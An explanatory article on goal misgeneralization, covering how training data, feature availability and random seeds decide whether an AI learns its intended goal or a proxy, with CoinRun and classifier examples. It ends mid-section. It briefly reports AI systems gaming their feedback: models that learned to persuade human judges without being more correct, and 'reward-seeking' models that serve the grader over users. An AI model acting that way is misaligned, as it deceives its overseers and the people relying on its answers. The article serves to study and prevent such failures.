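# Giving the intended goal a reliable margin over proxy goals in alignment training

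## Intended goals, proxy goals and the idea of a margin

CoinRun is a simple video game that researchers use to study how AI systems learn. A character starts at the left end of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and scores only by touching a coin, which earns 10 points. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents (programs that choose the character's moves from the image on the screen) on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. The agents became good at reaching it. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They did collect some coins, but apparently by accident, because the agent's score hardly changed when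 Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with an invisible coin.

The designers' *intended goal* was for the agent to collect coins. "Run to the right" is a *proxy goal*, a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not in some later situations. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when a system stays capable in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal there. Here, as in Shah and colleagues' work, a system has a goal if an observer can describe its behaviour as doing some task well, whether or not the system represents that goal internally or desires it.

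Incompetence is a different failure from pursuing a proxy goal, and often a milder one. Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert partner. When its view of the world was turned upside down, the agent got stuck. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed skilfully and kept losing points, which is worse than standing still.

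At first, researchers can only guess even which proxy an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents might have learned to run right, or to go to the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the end wall. It kept running through the wall all 114 times it got that far, which fits "run right" better. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates at the wall, so the same agent had learned two different proxies.

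### How training shapes behaviour

The CoinRun agents are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes training as adjusting these weights when the network makes mistakes. The usual method is gradient descent. The training program measures the network's error on a batch of examples as a single number, called the loss. It calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with another batch.

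In its basic form, the loss depends only on what the network does on the training examples, and no part of this procedure refers to goals. Two settings of the weights that produce the same behaviour on those examples therefore have the same loss, no matter how differently they would behave on other inputs.

In *reinforcement learning* the system acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more of it. The reward in CoinRun is a line of code. Nobody can write such a line for "give helpful advice", so developers of language models often train a second network to supply the number. This is a *reward model*. People look at two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*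 (2025) gives the standard formula:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2))$$

Here x is the request, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the chance that a person prefers the first answer is 50%, and if the first answer scores 2 points higher, the chance is about 88%. The *grader* is whatever assigns the reward, whether a reward model, a suite of software tests or another AI.

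Reinforcement learning usually comes late in the training of a language model. The model first learns from an enormous body of text (*pre-training*), and developers then train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples (*fine-tuning*). In the classic recipe that Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers fine-tune the model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert describes reward models as proxies for the true objective, so what earns reward can differ from what people want even before the language model has learned anything from the scores.

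Chance affects a training run through the *seed*, the number that fixes the run's random choices. In fine-tuning, the seed acts mainly through the initial values of the weights and the order of the training batches, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). In a game, the seed can also determine which levels the agent meets, as it did in the maze experiments in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023). In those experiments, a new seed could change which object an agent went for without reducing its skill.

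These differences can stay hidden during training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found that image classifiers differing only in their seed could perform quite differently on corrupted images. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pre-trained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. After the models were fine-tuned on a new task, their accuracy on combinations of cities absent from the fine-tuning data ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

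### Measuring the intended goal's lead

When both goals earn reward in training, we can compare how often each one does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses *predictivity* to mean how reliably a feature of the input indicates the correct label. The same measure works for goals if we define predictivity as the share of training cases in which a feature agrees with the label, or a goal agrees with the reward. An invented set of ten CoinRun levels shows how to calculate it.

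| Level | Where the coin lies | Does "get the coin" earn the reward? | Does "run to the right end" earn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | At the right end | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | On a ledge behind the start | Yes | No |
| Predictivity | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 9/10 = 0.9 |

Level 10 is a *disagreement case*, a training case in which the intended goal and the proxy call for different behaviour. The *disagreement share*, written α, is one in ten, or 0.1. The *margin* is the amount by which the intended goal's predictivity exceeds that of the strongest proxy, here 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. (Machine learning has another "margin", the distance between an example and a classifier's decision boundary, which is unrelated.)

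The margin must be measured against the strongest proxy. If the coin is the only yellow object in all ten levels, then "touch yellow things" succeeds in every level, including level 10, and the true margin is zero. Langosco and colleagues saw a similar failure in a maze game, where agents that had learned to find a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. To anticipate this, a designer who meant "find the line" would have had to think of colour beforehand.

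Moving the coin does not always create a disagreement case either. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a stricter test. A level fails to distinguish the goals if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. For example, if the coin is halfway along a passage too narrow to get round, an agent that runs right still collects it, so pursuing the proxy loses no reward.

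Predictivity also doesn't account for how easily a network can extract and use a feature, which Hermann and colleagues call the feature's *availability*. They found that a network can come to rely on a highly available feature even when a less available one predicts the labels better. A positive margin therefore favors the intended goal, but it may be too small to outweigh a proxy goal's greater availability.

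### Absent, weak and misleading evidence

The original CoinRun training had no disagreement cases. Both goals fitted every level, so the margin was zero. More levels of the same kind would not have helped because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, such levels never provide a training signal against the proxy. According to Shah and colleagues, which goal emerges in this situation depends on the built-in tendencies of the network and training method and on random effects such as the initial weights.

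The problem can arise without a neural network. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical flight-booking assistant that infers a customer's tastes from past bookings. The customer likes cheap daytime flights without stops. But the few past bookings also fit a customer who hates stops and likes expensive night flights, and an assistant that infers those tastes instead will book expensive night flights the customer doesn't want.

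With only a few disagreement cases, the data favour the intended goal only weakly. An agent that always runs right in the invented table still earns nine-tenths of the available reward, and training that stops slightly short of the maximum can produce such an agent. Shah and colleagues trained an agent under similar conditions in a small game. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no points. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, so monsters were almost always present and shields were almost always worth having. In 200-step episodes, the monsters were often all gone after a while, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its behaviour lay somewhere between the two goals. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not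 have this problem. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of the training levels also greatly reduced the failure.

All this assumes that the reward is right when the goals disagree. Suppose a bug in level 10 gives the points for reaching the right end instead of the coin. The intended goal now has a predictivity of 0.9, the proxy has 1.0, and the margin is −0.1. More generally, with a single proxy, let q be the share of disagreement cases in which the grader rewards the intended behaviour, and suppose it rewards the proxy behaviour in the rest. The cases where the goals agree count equally for both and cancel out, leaving

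$$\text{margin} = \alpha q - \alpha(1 - q) = \alpha(2q - 1).$$

If the grader makes no errors, q is 1 and the margin equals the disagreement share. When q is 0.5, the margin is zero no matter how many disagreement cases the designers add. When q is below 0.5, adding more of these cases reduces the margin.

Researchers usually distinguish this problem from goal misgeneralization, and call it *specification gaming* or *goal misspecification*, because the feedback itself is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at persuading the people judging them, without getting more of the answers right. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) study a very general proxy of this kind called *reward-seeking*, in which a model chooses actions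 by what it believes the grader rewards instead of what users or developers want. A reward-seeking model and one with the intended goal act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Where the grader's rewards differ from what the developers intended, gradient descent directly trains the model away from the intended action.

It can be hard to tell afterwards whether weak evidence or faulty reward caused a failure. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that its training had included few harmful requests, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the data about as well as the intended goal. But the people rating the answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, and they may have preferred the harmful ones. One of the model's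 developers guessed that the raters had simply been inconsistent. Adding harmful requests to the training would help if the evidence was weak, but could do damage if the reward was faulty, unless the ratings changed as well.

### What makes a margin reliable

Average performance can hide the failures that matter here. For example, two training procedures might each be run with 100 seeds and then tested with the coin in random places. With the first procedure, every agent reaches the coin in 95% of levels. With the second, 95 agents always reach it and five always run past it. Both average 95%, but a developer who trains and releases a single model using the second procedure has a one in twenty chance of releasing one that ignores the coin.

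A *reliable margin* is therefore one large enough that the agent pursues the intended goal over the proxies on a stated, high share of seeds. The definition also needs a threshold for what counts as pursuing a goal, since agents can fall between two goals or hit a target by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for one object stepped on another, invisible one about 20% of the time, so they treated an 80% rate of choosing an object as a full preference for it. A small sample of seeds is weak evidence of a reliable margin, because a procedure that fails on one seed in four will still succeed on ten in a row about 6% of the time.

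Can designers of reward models, training environments and fine-tuning data secure such a margin, and can they know beforehand how large it must be? Shah and colleagues' framework leaves the required size open, because it shows that either goal can result from training but "does not predict in advance" which one will. Four years later, Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still found no principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines what it pursues in new environments, although it proposes a method for predicting this in simple mazes. The maze agents carried values from a first stage of training into a second stage that no longer rewarded those values. Frontier models go through several training stages, so the margin in the final stage's data may not be the only one that matters.

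## How predictivity, ease of learning and chance decide which goal is learned

Most of the evidence about how goals compete comes from classifiers, networks that assign a label to each input. In a classifier, features compete, such as the bird in a photograph and the background behind it, and an experimenter can set exactly how often each feature agrees with the label. Gradient descent shapes classifiers and agents in much the same way, so these experiments are a useful guide. But they leave out the effect of an agent's behaviour on what it learns next. An agent that always runs right may never find a coin on the ledge behind it, and then that case, where the goals disagree, does little to change its goal.

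### A small model of two competing features

A model with only two features illustrates how predictivity, availability and chance combine. The model is not a published result, but it uses a *diagonal linear network*, a kind of network that theorists have studied. *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Berthier, 2022) describes these networks as a toy simplification of neural networks.

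Every input has an intended feature and a proxy feature. Each feature takes the value +a or −a, and the label y is +1 or −1. The size a represents availability, because the network can use a larger signal more easily. The network multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds the two results, and predicts the label from the sign of the total, f. Training adjusts a number u for each feature, and the weight is its square, w = u². This imitates a signal that passes through two connections in a row, where strengthening one has little effect while the other is weak.

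At the start both weights are close to zero, and so is f. Under the usual loss for classifiers, ln(1 + e^(−yf)), every example then pushes each weight by half the product of the label and the feature. That product is +a when the feature agrees with the label and −a when it disagrees, so for a feature with predictivity p it averages a(2p − 1). The term 2p − 1 is the correlation between the feature and the label. It is 1 for a feature that is always right and 0 for one that is right half the time. Because w = u², the push on u is 2u times the push on w, which gives

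$$\frac{du}{dt} = s\,u, \qquad s = a(2p-1), \qquad u(t) = u(0)\,e^{st}.$$

This is exponential growth, as with compound interest. A feature is large enough to influence the predictions when u is roughly 1, and it takes a time of ln(1/u(0))/s to get there. The intended feature (I) therefore grows large before the proxy (P) only if

$$\frac{s_I}{s_P} > \frac{\ln(1/u_I(0))}{\ln(1/u_P(0))}.$$

The left side is the intended feature's growth-rate advantage. The right side compares the distances the two features still have to travel, measured on a logarithmic scale.

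Chance matters because the random seed sets the features' starting values. Suppose a typical starting value is 0.01, but an unlucky seed gives the intended feature only a third of that, about 0.0033, and gives the proxy three times as much, 0.03. The logarithmic distances are then 5.70 and 3.51, so the intended feature has to grow 5.70/3.51 = 1.63 times as fast as the proxy. If the intended feature is always right and the two features are equally available, the proxy's correlation with the label must be below 1/1.63, or 0.61. The proxy must therefore be right in less than about 81% of cases, which is a required margin of 0.19. If the proxy is twice as available, the same seed lowers the limit to about 65% and raises the required margin to 0.35.

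| Starting values (intended, proxy) | Growth-rate advantage needed | Limit on proxy's predictivity if equally available | Limit if proxy is twice as available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.0033, 0.03 | 1.63 | 81% | 65% |
| 0.000033, 0.0003 | 1.27 | 89% | 70% |

The last row repeats the unlucky start of the row above it, but with all the starting values 100 times smaller. Both features then have further to grow, so a difference in growth rate has more time to outweigh the unlucky start.

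A reliable margin has to hold on a stated share of seeds, so we need to know how much the starting values vary. Suppose the two features' starting values are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve in which one standard deviation is a factor of three. With a growth-rate advantage of 1.63, the intended feature is then learned first on about 92% of seeds. Reaching 99% takes an advantage of about 2.5, which requires an equally available proxy to be right in less than about 70% of cases.

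Some of this carries over to larger networks that are closely related. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved that as the starting values shrink towards zero, training switches features on one after another. But the numbers depend heavily on the square in w = u². *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) treats the general case, in which the weight is u raised to the power L for a network with L layers. If we use u³ in the illustration, growth is proportional to u² instead of u, and a small starting value becomes a much greater handicap. The advantage the intended goal needs on the unlucky seed rises from 1.63 to about 9.2, so an equally available proxy must be right in less than about 55% of cases.

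### Why coming first need not be final

The exponential formula holds only while both weights are small. After that, the features affect each other's learning, because each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability the network still assigns to the wrong label.

Suppose the network has first learned a proxy that is right in 90% of cases, and now gives the proxy's label a probability of 0.9. The wrong label then gets a probability of 0.1 when the proxy is right and 0.9 when it is wrong. The average push towards a perfectly predictive intended feature is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. In general, the push is 2α(1 − α), where α is the disagreement share. Half of it comes from the disagreement cases, although they make up only 10% of the total here. The intended feature therefore keeps growing and can still overtake the proxy if training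 goes on long enough. With a disagreement share of 1%, however, the push is only about 0.02, or 4% of its starting value.

Researchers call this effect *gradient starvation*. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined it precisely in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). By their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the network's final response to the second. They proved that this happens between two linked features of unequal strength in a simplified, very wide network.

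In a small demonstration, they also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two groups of points on a plane. At first it used both the horizontal and the vertical position. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the groups by horizontal position alone, the network ignored the vertical position. Training for longer didn't change this, and neither did several standard adjustments to the training method. A penalty on large outputs did help, which stops the network from becoming so confident in one feature that the examples no longer push it towards the other.

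LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved how strong the suppression can be. In their data, the label depends on whether two bits differ (XOR), so neither bit predicts it alone. A third bit, the proxy, agrees with the label in all but a small share of cases, and the remaining bits are noise. The theorem covers a two-layer network and a share of disagreements that shrinks towards zero as the number of bits grows. The network learns the proxy first, and exponentially fast. After about as much training as it would need to learn XOR without a proxy, it gets nearly all the cases where the proxy agrees with the label right, and nearly all those where it disagrees wrong. This happens with probability close to 1, so the choice of seed hardly matters in this setting.

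If the disagreement share stays fixed, the intended rule can recover. LaBonte and Muthukumar ran simulations with 100 bits and batches of 5,000 examples. In a run with a disagreement share of 0.1, the proxy suppressed the XOR rule. With large enough shares, several neurons picked up the rule after about 500 steps, and it overtook the proxy. The network did not forget the proxy, though. Some neurons responded to one feature and some to the other. For a single idealized neuron, the researchers calculated how fast the XOR rule grows once the proxy has settled:

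$$R(\alpha) = 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The factor 2α(1 − α) is the same weakened push as in the illustration. Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves a tenth as many disagreement cases and lowers R from about 0.40 to about 0.09, so the intended rule takes more than four times as long to catch up.

In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) found evidence that the intended feature often does catch up with the proxy when data and training time are unlimited. They trained two-layer networks on strings of bits, with a complex intended feature and a simpler proxy, and measured how long the networks took to learn the intended one. Making the proxy more predictive had little effect up to a certain point, after which the training time rose suddenly. Even when the proxy was right in 99% of cases, the networks eventually learned the intended feature perfectly. With a limited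 set of examples, however, slower learning led to worse final performance. A developer who stops training on schedule could therefore end up with a model that has learned the proxy, even if the same data would have taught it the intended goal with more training time.

More training doesn't always help, because a network can fit the disagreement cases by memorizing them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear model 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always matched the label, another was a proxy that was ten times larger and matched it in 90% of cases, and the rest were random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly, but it scored below 40% on new data in which the proxy was usually wrong. It had used the proxy for most examples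 and memorized the noise in the disagreement cases. Once it had fitted those cases, they no longer moved it towards the intended feature.

Puli and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent, which tends towards the solution that separates the training examples with the smallest weights. A large proxy signal needs only a small weight. The intended feature's margin of 0.1 wasn't enough when there were few disagreement cases and many irrelevant details to memorize.

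### Simple features and available features

In these examples, the proxy was usually simpler than the intended feature or gave a larger signal. Standard training tends to find simple solutions, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. This bias often helps, because a network that learns a simple rule will usually do better on new data than one that memorizes its examples. It does harm when the proxy is simpler than the intended goal.

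In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed that networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features predict the labels better. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two labels. In one of their datasets, the simple feature needed only one piece but was 95% predictive. Several complex features were 100% predictive, but the labels alternated in seven bands along each of them. The networks reached about 95% accuracy, the most the simple feature allows. Scrambling that feature reduced accuracy to 50%, while scrambling the complex ones had no effect. When the simple feature was removed from the data, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%. Trying different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings didn't change the outcome.

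The same researchers also joined pairs of images, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a car or truck in the other. Both halves indicated the label, but several standard image networks used only the digit. One of these networks was able to learn the vehicles, reaching 95.4% accuracy on them alone. Ignoring the vehicles may not be inevitable, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found networks that do use them on the same task.

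A feature's availability depends on the strength of its signal as well as its simplicity. In 2023 Hermann and colleagues varied signal strength, using 3,200 training examples and averaging over 10 runs. The intended feature was right in 90% of cases, and the proxy was less predictive but had a signal up to 64 times as strong. When the difference in strength was large enough, networks relied on the proxy more than the data justified, even when it was right in only 85% of cases. This over-reliance was greater in deeper networks. In a similar test with images, where each feature was the colour of a shape, an image network relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive.

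Linear models in these experiments were nearly unbiased, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues' result. The likely reason is that Hermann and colleagues' data contained only the two features, so a linear model had no noise it could use to memorize exceptions.

Hermann and colleagues also tested photographs from Waterbirds, a dataset in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the background is the proxy. They kept the predictivity of the bird at 0.99 and varied that of the background. They compared the networks with an ideal statistical classifier, which gives each feature exactly the influence its predictivity warrants. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy fell sharply on birds in front of the wrong background. The ideal classifier's accuracy changed far less, so predictivity alone does not explain the networks' reliance on the background.

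The researchers also reduced this reliance without changing how often the background matched the bird. Accuracy on the mismatched photographs rose when they made the bird larger, removed patches of the background or took away its colour. Designers can therefore sometimes help a model learn the intended feature by making the proxy harder to use, even if they can't find more disagreement cases.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) tried to measure availability inside the network. They used the neural tangent kernel, which describes mathematically how a training step on one example changes the network's output on the others. The kernel separates what the network can learn into patterns, each with its own learning speed. In Waterbirds and several other image datasets, the proxies were less predictive than the intended features but closer to the fastest-learned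 patterns. For linear networks, Lim and colleagues proved that a pattern shared by a larger group of examples is learned faster and can keep more influence after training. Availability therefore depends partly on the dataset, so designers can't look it up as a fixed property of each feature. Lim and colleagues also showed that the influence can persist when training penalizes overconfident outputs, as Pezeshki and colleagues recommended, so the preference for small weights is not the only cause.

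### When the same data need different margins

Theorists have derived conditions under which a network learns the proxy first, and they disagree about how strongly availability counts. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, studied a two-layer network on inputs made up of patches. One patch contains the intended feature with strength β_c, another contains the proxy with strength β_s, and the rest are noise. If the intended feature is always right and p is the proxy's predictivity in the training data (the paper writes α̂), the network learns the proxy first when

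$$\beta_s^3(2p-1) > \beta_c^3.$$

The strengths are cubed because each neuron in this network cubes its input. By the time the network has learned the proxy, it has learned almost nothing about the intended feature and gets the cases where the two disagree wrong. If the intended feature is stronger, the network learns it first, even when the proxy is right in most cases.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a similar condition for very wide networks, using the same kernel approximation as Lim and colleagues. In their version strength is not cubed:

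$$\beta_s(2p-1) > \beta_c.$$

This is the same rule as in the illustration when both features start at the same value. It applies early in training, when the network's average output favours the wrong label on every disagreement case.

Under Fazla and Hashemi's condition, a proxy twice as strong as the intended feature is learned first if it is right in more than 75% of cases. Under Deng and colleagues' condition, 56% is enough. With the same examples and features, a designer would therefore need a margin of at least 0.25 for the first network and 0.44 for the second to avoid meeting these conditions. Even 0.44 would not guarantee success, because Deng and colleagues' results don't settle what happens when the proxy is stronger but not predictive enough to meet their condition. Chance differences in starting values also matter more in their network, because growth there is proportional to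 the square of the current value, as in the illustration with u³.

The choice of optimizer, the rule for turning calculated errors into weight changes, matters too. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared optimizers on recognizing handwritten digits, with a single added pixel as the proxy. When the pixel was faint, ordinary gradient descent relied on the digit more than a newer optimizer called Muon did. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better, because it learned both features at once while ordinary gradient descent concentrated on the stronger one.

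The margin is a proportion, so it takes no account of how many examples there are. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a reason why the number matters. They treat learning as a way to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total includes the bits needed to describe the rule, which are paid once, and the bits needed to correct its errors, which are paid again for every example. A complex but accurate rule is the shorter description only when the number of examples N is large enough:

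$$N > \frac{L_I - L_P}{D_P - D_I}.$$

L is the length of each rule, and D is the number of bits it adds per example. As an invented example, suppose the intended rule is always right and takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the proxy. A proxy that is right in 90% of cases adds about 0.47 bits per example, so the intended rule becomes the better choice after about 2,100 examples. If the proxy is right in 99% of cases, this takes about 12,400 examples.

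Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured digits, where the label depended on the digit but the colour also predicted it. They varied how reliable and complex the features were, and trained networks on datasets of different sizes. The points at which the networks switched from one feature to the other had a correlation of 0.976 with the theory's predictions, although the switch was gradual and the theory predicts a sudden one. Larger datasets weren't always safer, because some images also carried complicated watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, and with enough data the networks learned the watermarks instead. The digit, which was the intended feature, had a negative margin in that case, but this didn't show when the networks were trained on less data.

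*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) shows that the type of network can change which proxies are dangerous. Each feature in the experiments was a *parity*, so its answer depended on whether a hidden half of a string of bits had an odd or even number of ones. A longer string makes the feature harder to learn, and flipping some of the answers makes it less predictive, so Paren could control availability and predictivity separately. He compared multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with small transformers, the type behind current language models. Each result is an average over at least five random seeds.

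When the data contained a single feature, transformers coped better with noisy answers but often failed to learn long parities. Perceptrons could learn longer ones if they had enough data, but tended to memorize noisy examples. More data widened these differences. In another test, the networks could use either of two features. One was always 8 bits long and right in 85% of cases, while Paren varied the length and predictivity of the other. With 80,000 or more training examples, both types of network learned to use the better feature in every combination of length and predictivity. With fewer examples, the perceptrons were usually better at picking up a highly predictive feature that was hard to learn.

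A harder test pitted one perfectly predictive feature against five easy ones that were each right only 60% of the time, giving the intended feature a margin of 0.4 over any single proxy. With 8,000 training examples, both perceptrons and transformers fitted about 99.9% of the data, but they generally struggled to use the perfect feature once it was 10 or more bits long. When the five weak features were only 2 bits long, they began to struggle at 14 bits. New examples in every batch improved the perceptrons, but the transformers often did worse, even with 100,000 training steps.

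The transformers had difficulty partly because they weren't trained for long enough. With one 18-bit feature, no noise and a fixed 10,000 steps, a transformer scored 76% on new examples after training on 8,000 examples, but only 50% after training on 80,000. When Paren increased the number of steps in line with the data, the transformer trained on the larger dataset scored 100%. The comparison between network types isn't exact, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as perceptrons of the same nominal width, and he trained them with different settings. All the networks were also far smaller than frontier models. Still, the results show that a margin measured on one type of network may not be enough for another.

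In these models, a proxy that is right exactly half the time is safe for every network, because its correlation with the label is zero and multiplying that by any availability still gives zero. Deng and colleagues proved this for their network: in a perfectly balanced dataset, the proxy receives no push from the beginning of training. Any predictivity above one half leaves room for a sufficiently available proxy to grow first. If the proxy is ten times as strong, for example, it grows first under the cubed condition when it is right in just 50.05% of cases. Designers can therefore conclude from predictivity alone that the intended goal has a sufficient margin only when they have removed the proxy's correlation completely. Otherwise, they also need to know how available each feature is to that particular network, how much the starting values vary between seeds, and whether there is enough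 data and training time for the intended goal to catch up.

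## Reinforcement-learning environments: adding cases where the goals disagree

The designer of a game or simulator can often create cases where the goals disagree by changing a few lines of code, such as the ones that place the coin in CoinRun. Deciding which cases to create, and how many, is harder, partly because a case's usefulness depends on what the agent already does.

### What an agent learns from one case

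In REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning methods, the agent plays a level, and training then makes each of its actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing, so the attempt leaves its weights unchanged. Many methods first subtract an estimate of the usual reward, so an attempt that earns less than usual makes the actions taken in it less likely. In REINFORCE, this subtraction makes the updates vary less but doesn't change their average.

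As an invented example, suppose every disagreement case contains a single fork, with the coin one way (reward 1) and the end of the level the other way (reward 0). The agent goes for the coin with probability p, and training adjusts z = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The average push on z is then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha\,p(1-p).$$

The disagreement share α appears because the other levels contain no such choice. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an agent that chooses at random, but about 0.02 for one that goes for the coin 2% of the time. An agent that starts at 20% needs a training time of about 6.5/α to reach 50%, while one that starts at 2% needs about 57/α. Doubling α halves both times. Disagreement cases are therefore much less effective once the agent has a firm habit of following the proxy. A real agent would probably take even longer, because the levels where the goals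 agree keep strengthening the habit of running right.

### Moving the coin and lengthening the game

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, moving the coin to a random position in a different percentage of the levels for each agent. Moving it in 2% of levels was enough to greatly reduce how often agents missed the coin and went to the end of the level, and larger percentages reduced this further. The researchers counted deaths and getting stuck separately, so they didn't mistake failures of skill for pursuit of the wrong goal. They didn't test any percentage between zero and 2%, so the experiment doesn't show how few moved coins would have been enough.

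Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. On average across 10 seeds, agents trained with coins only in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. The training coins didn't have to cover every position for the agents to learn the intended goal.

Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze. They trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. The researchers then placed the cheese randomly in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. Performance improved, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, probably because an agent that heads for the corner ends up close to the cheese anyway and loses little reward. The effect of a disagreement case depends on how much reward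 the agent loses by following the proxy, which the disagreement share doesn't measure.

Designers can also add missing situations to training without knowing which proxy goal an agent might learn. In Shah and colleagues' monster game, longer training episodes were enough to stop agents from learning to collect useless shields, because agents often destroyed all the monsters and had to keep playing without them. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes, and once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

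Sometimes the goals disagree only once the agent has become more skilled. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer remain. A beginner chops so few trees that chopping more serves both "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably". As the agent improved, it cleared the forest in most copies of the game, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to hold back. When the researchers allowed regrowth to stop completely, the agent drove the trees extinct and couldn't recover, so the disagreement case came too late to be useful.

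### Why general variety is not enough

The original CoinRun levels already varied in their layout, obstacles and enemies. Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires this kind of variety. Agents trained without it tend to memorize sequences of moves and perform poorly in new levels, while those trained with it learn skills that work almost anywhere and can use them to pursue the wrong goal.

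A language model can fail in a similar way. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each, the model had to ask for the values of the unknowns in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then work out the answer. Every expression had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but when there were none, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. A dialogue with no unknowns would have distinguished "ask for what you need" from "always ask something first", which more dialogues with two unknowns could not have done.

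Designers can only add such a case if they notice which features stay fixed in their training data. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to organize a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. Varying the friends, dates and restaurants would not show whether the assistant's goal was to book restaurants or to arrange meetings the way she preferred. Training data have too many fixed features like this for anyone to list and vary them all. Even well-chosen cases leave some proxies in place, since a reward-seeking agent behaves correctly wherever the reward is correct.

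### When rare cases can be ignored

Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out when a training method can safely neglect the disagreement cases. They scale an agent's total reward in a level, called its *return*, to lie between 0 and 1. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy earns a return on the intended goal more than C below the best possible. The definition requires only one such policy because another may succeed by luck. For example, if two equally short routes lead to the corner and one passes through the cheese, an agent whose only goal is the corner may still collect the cheese.

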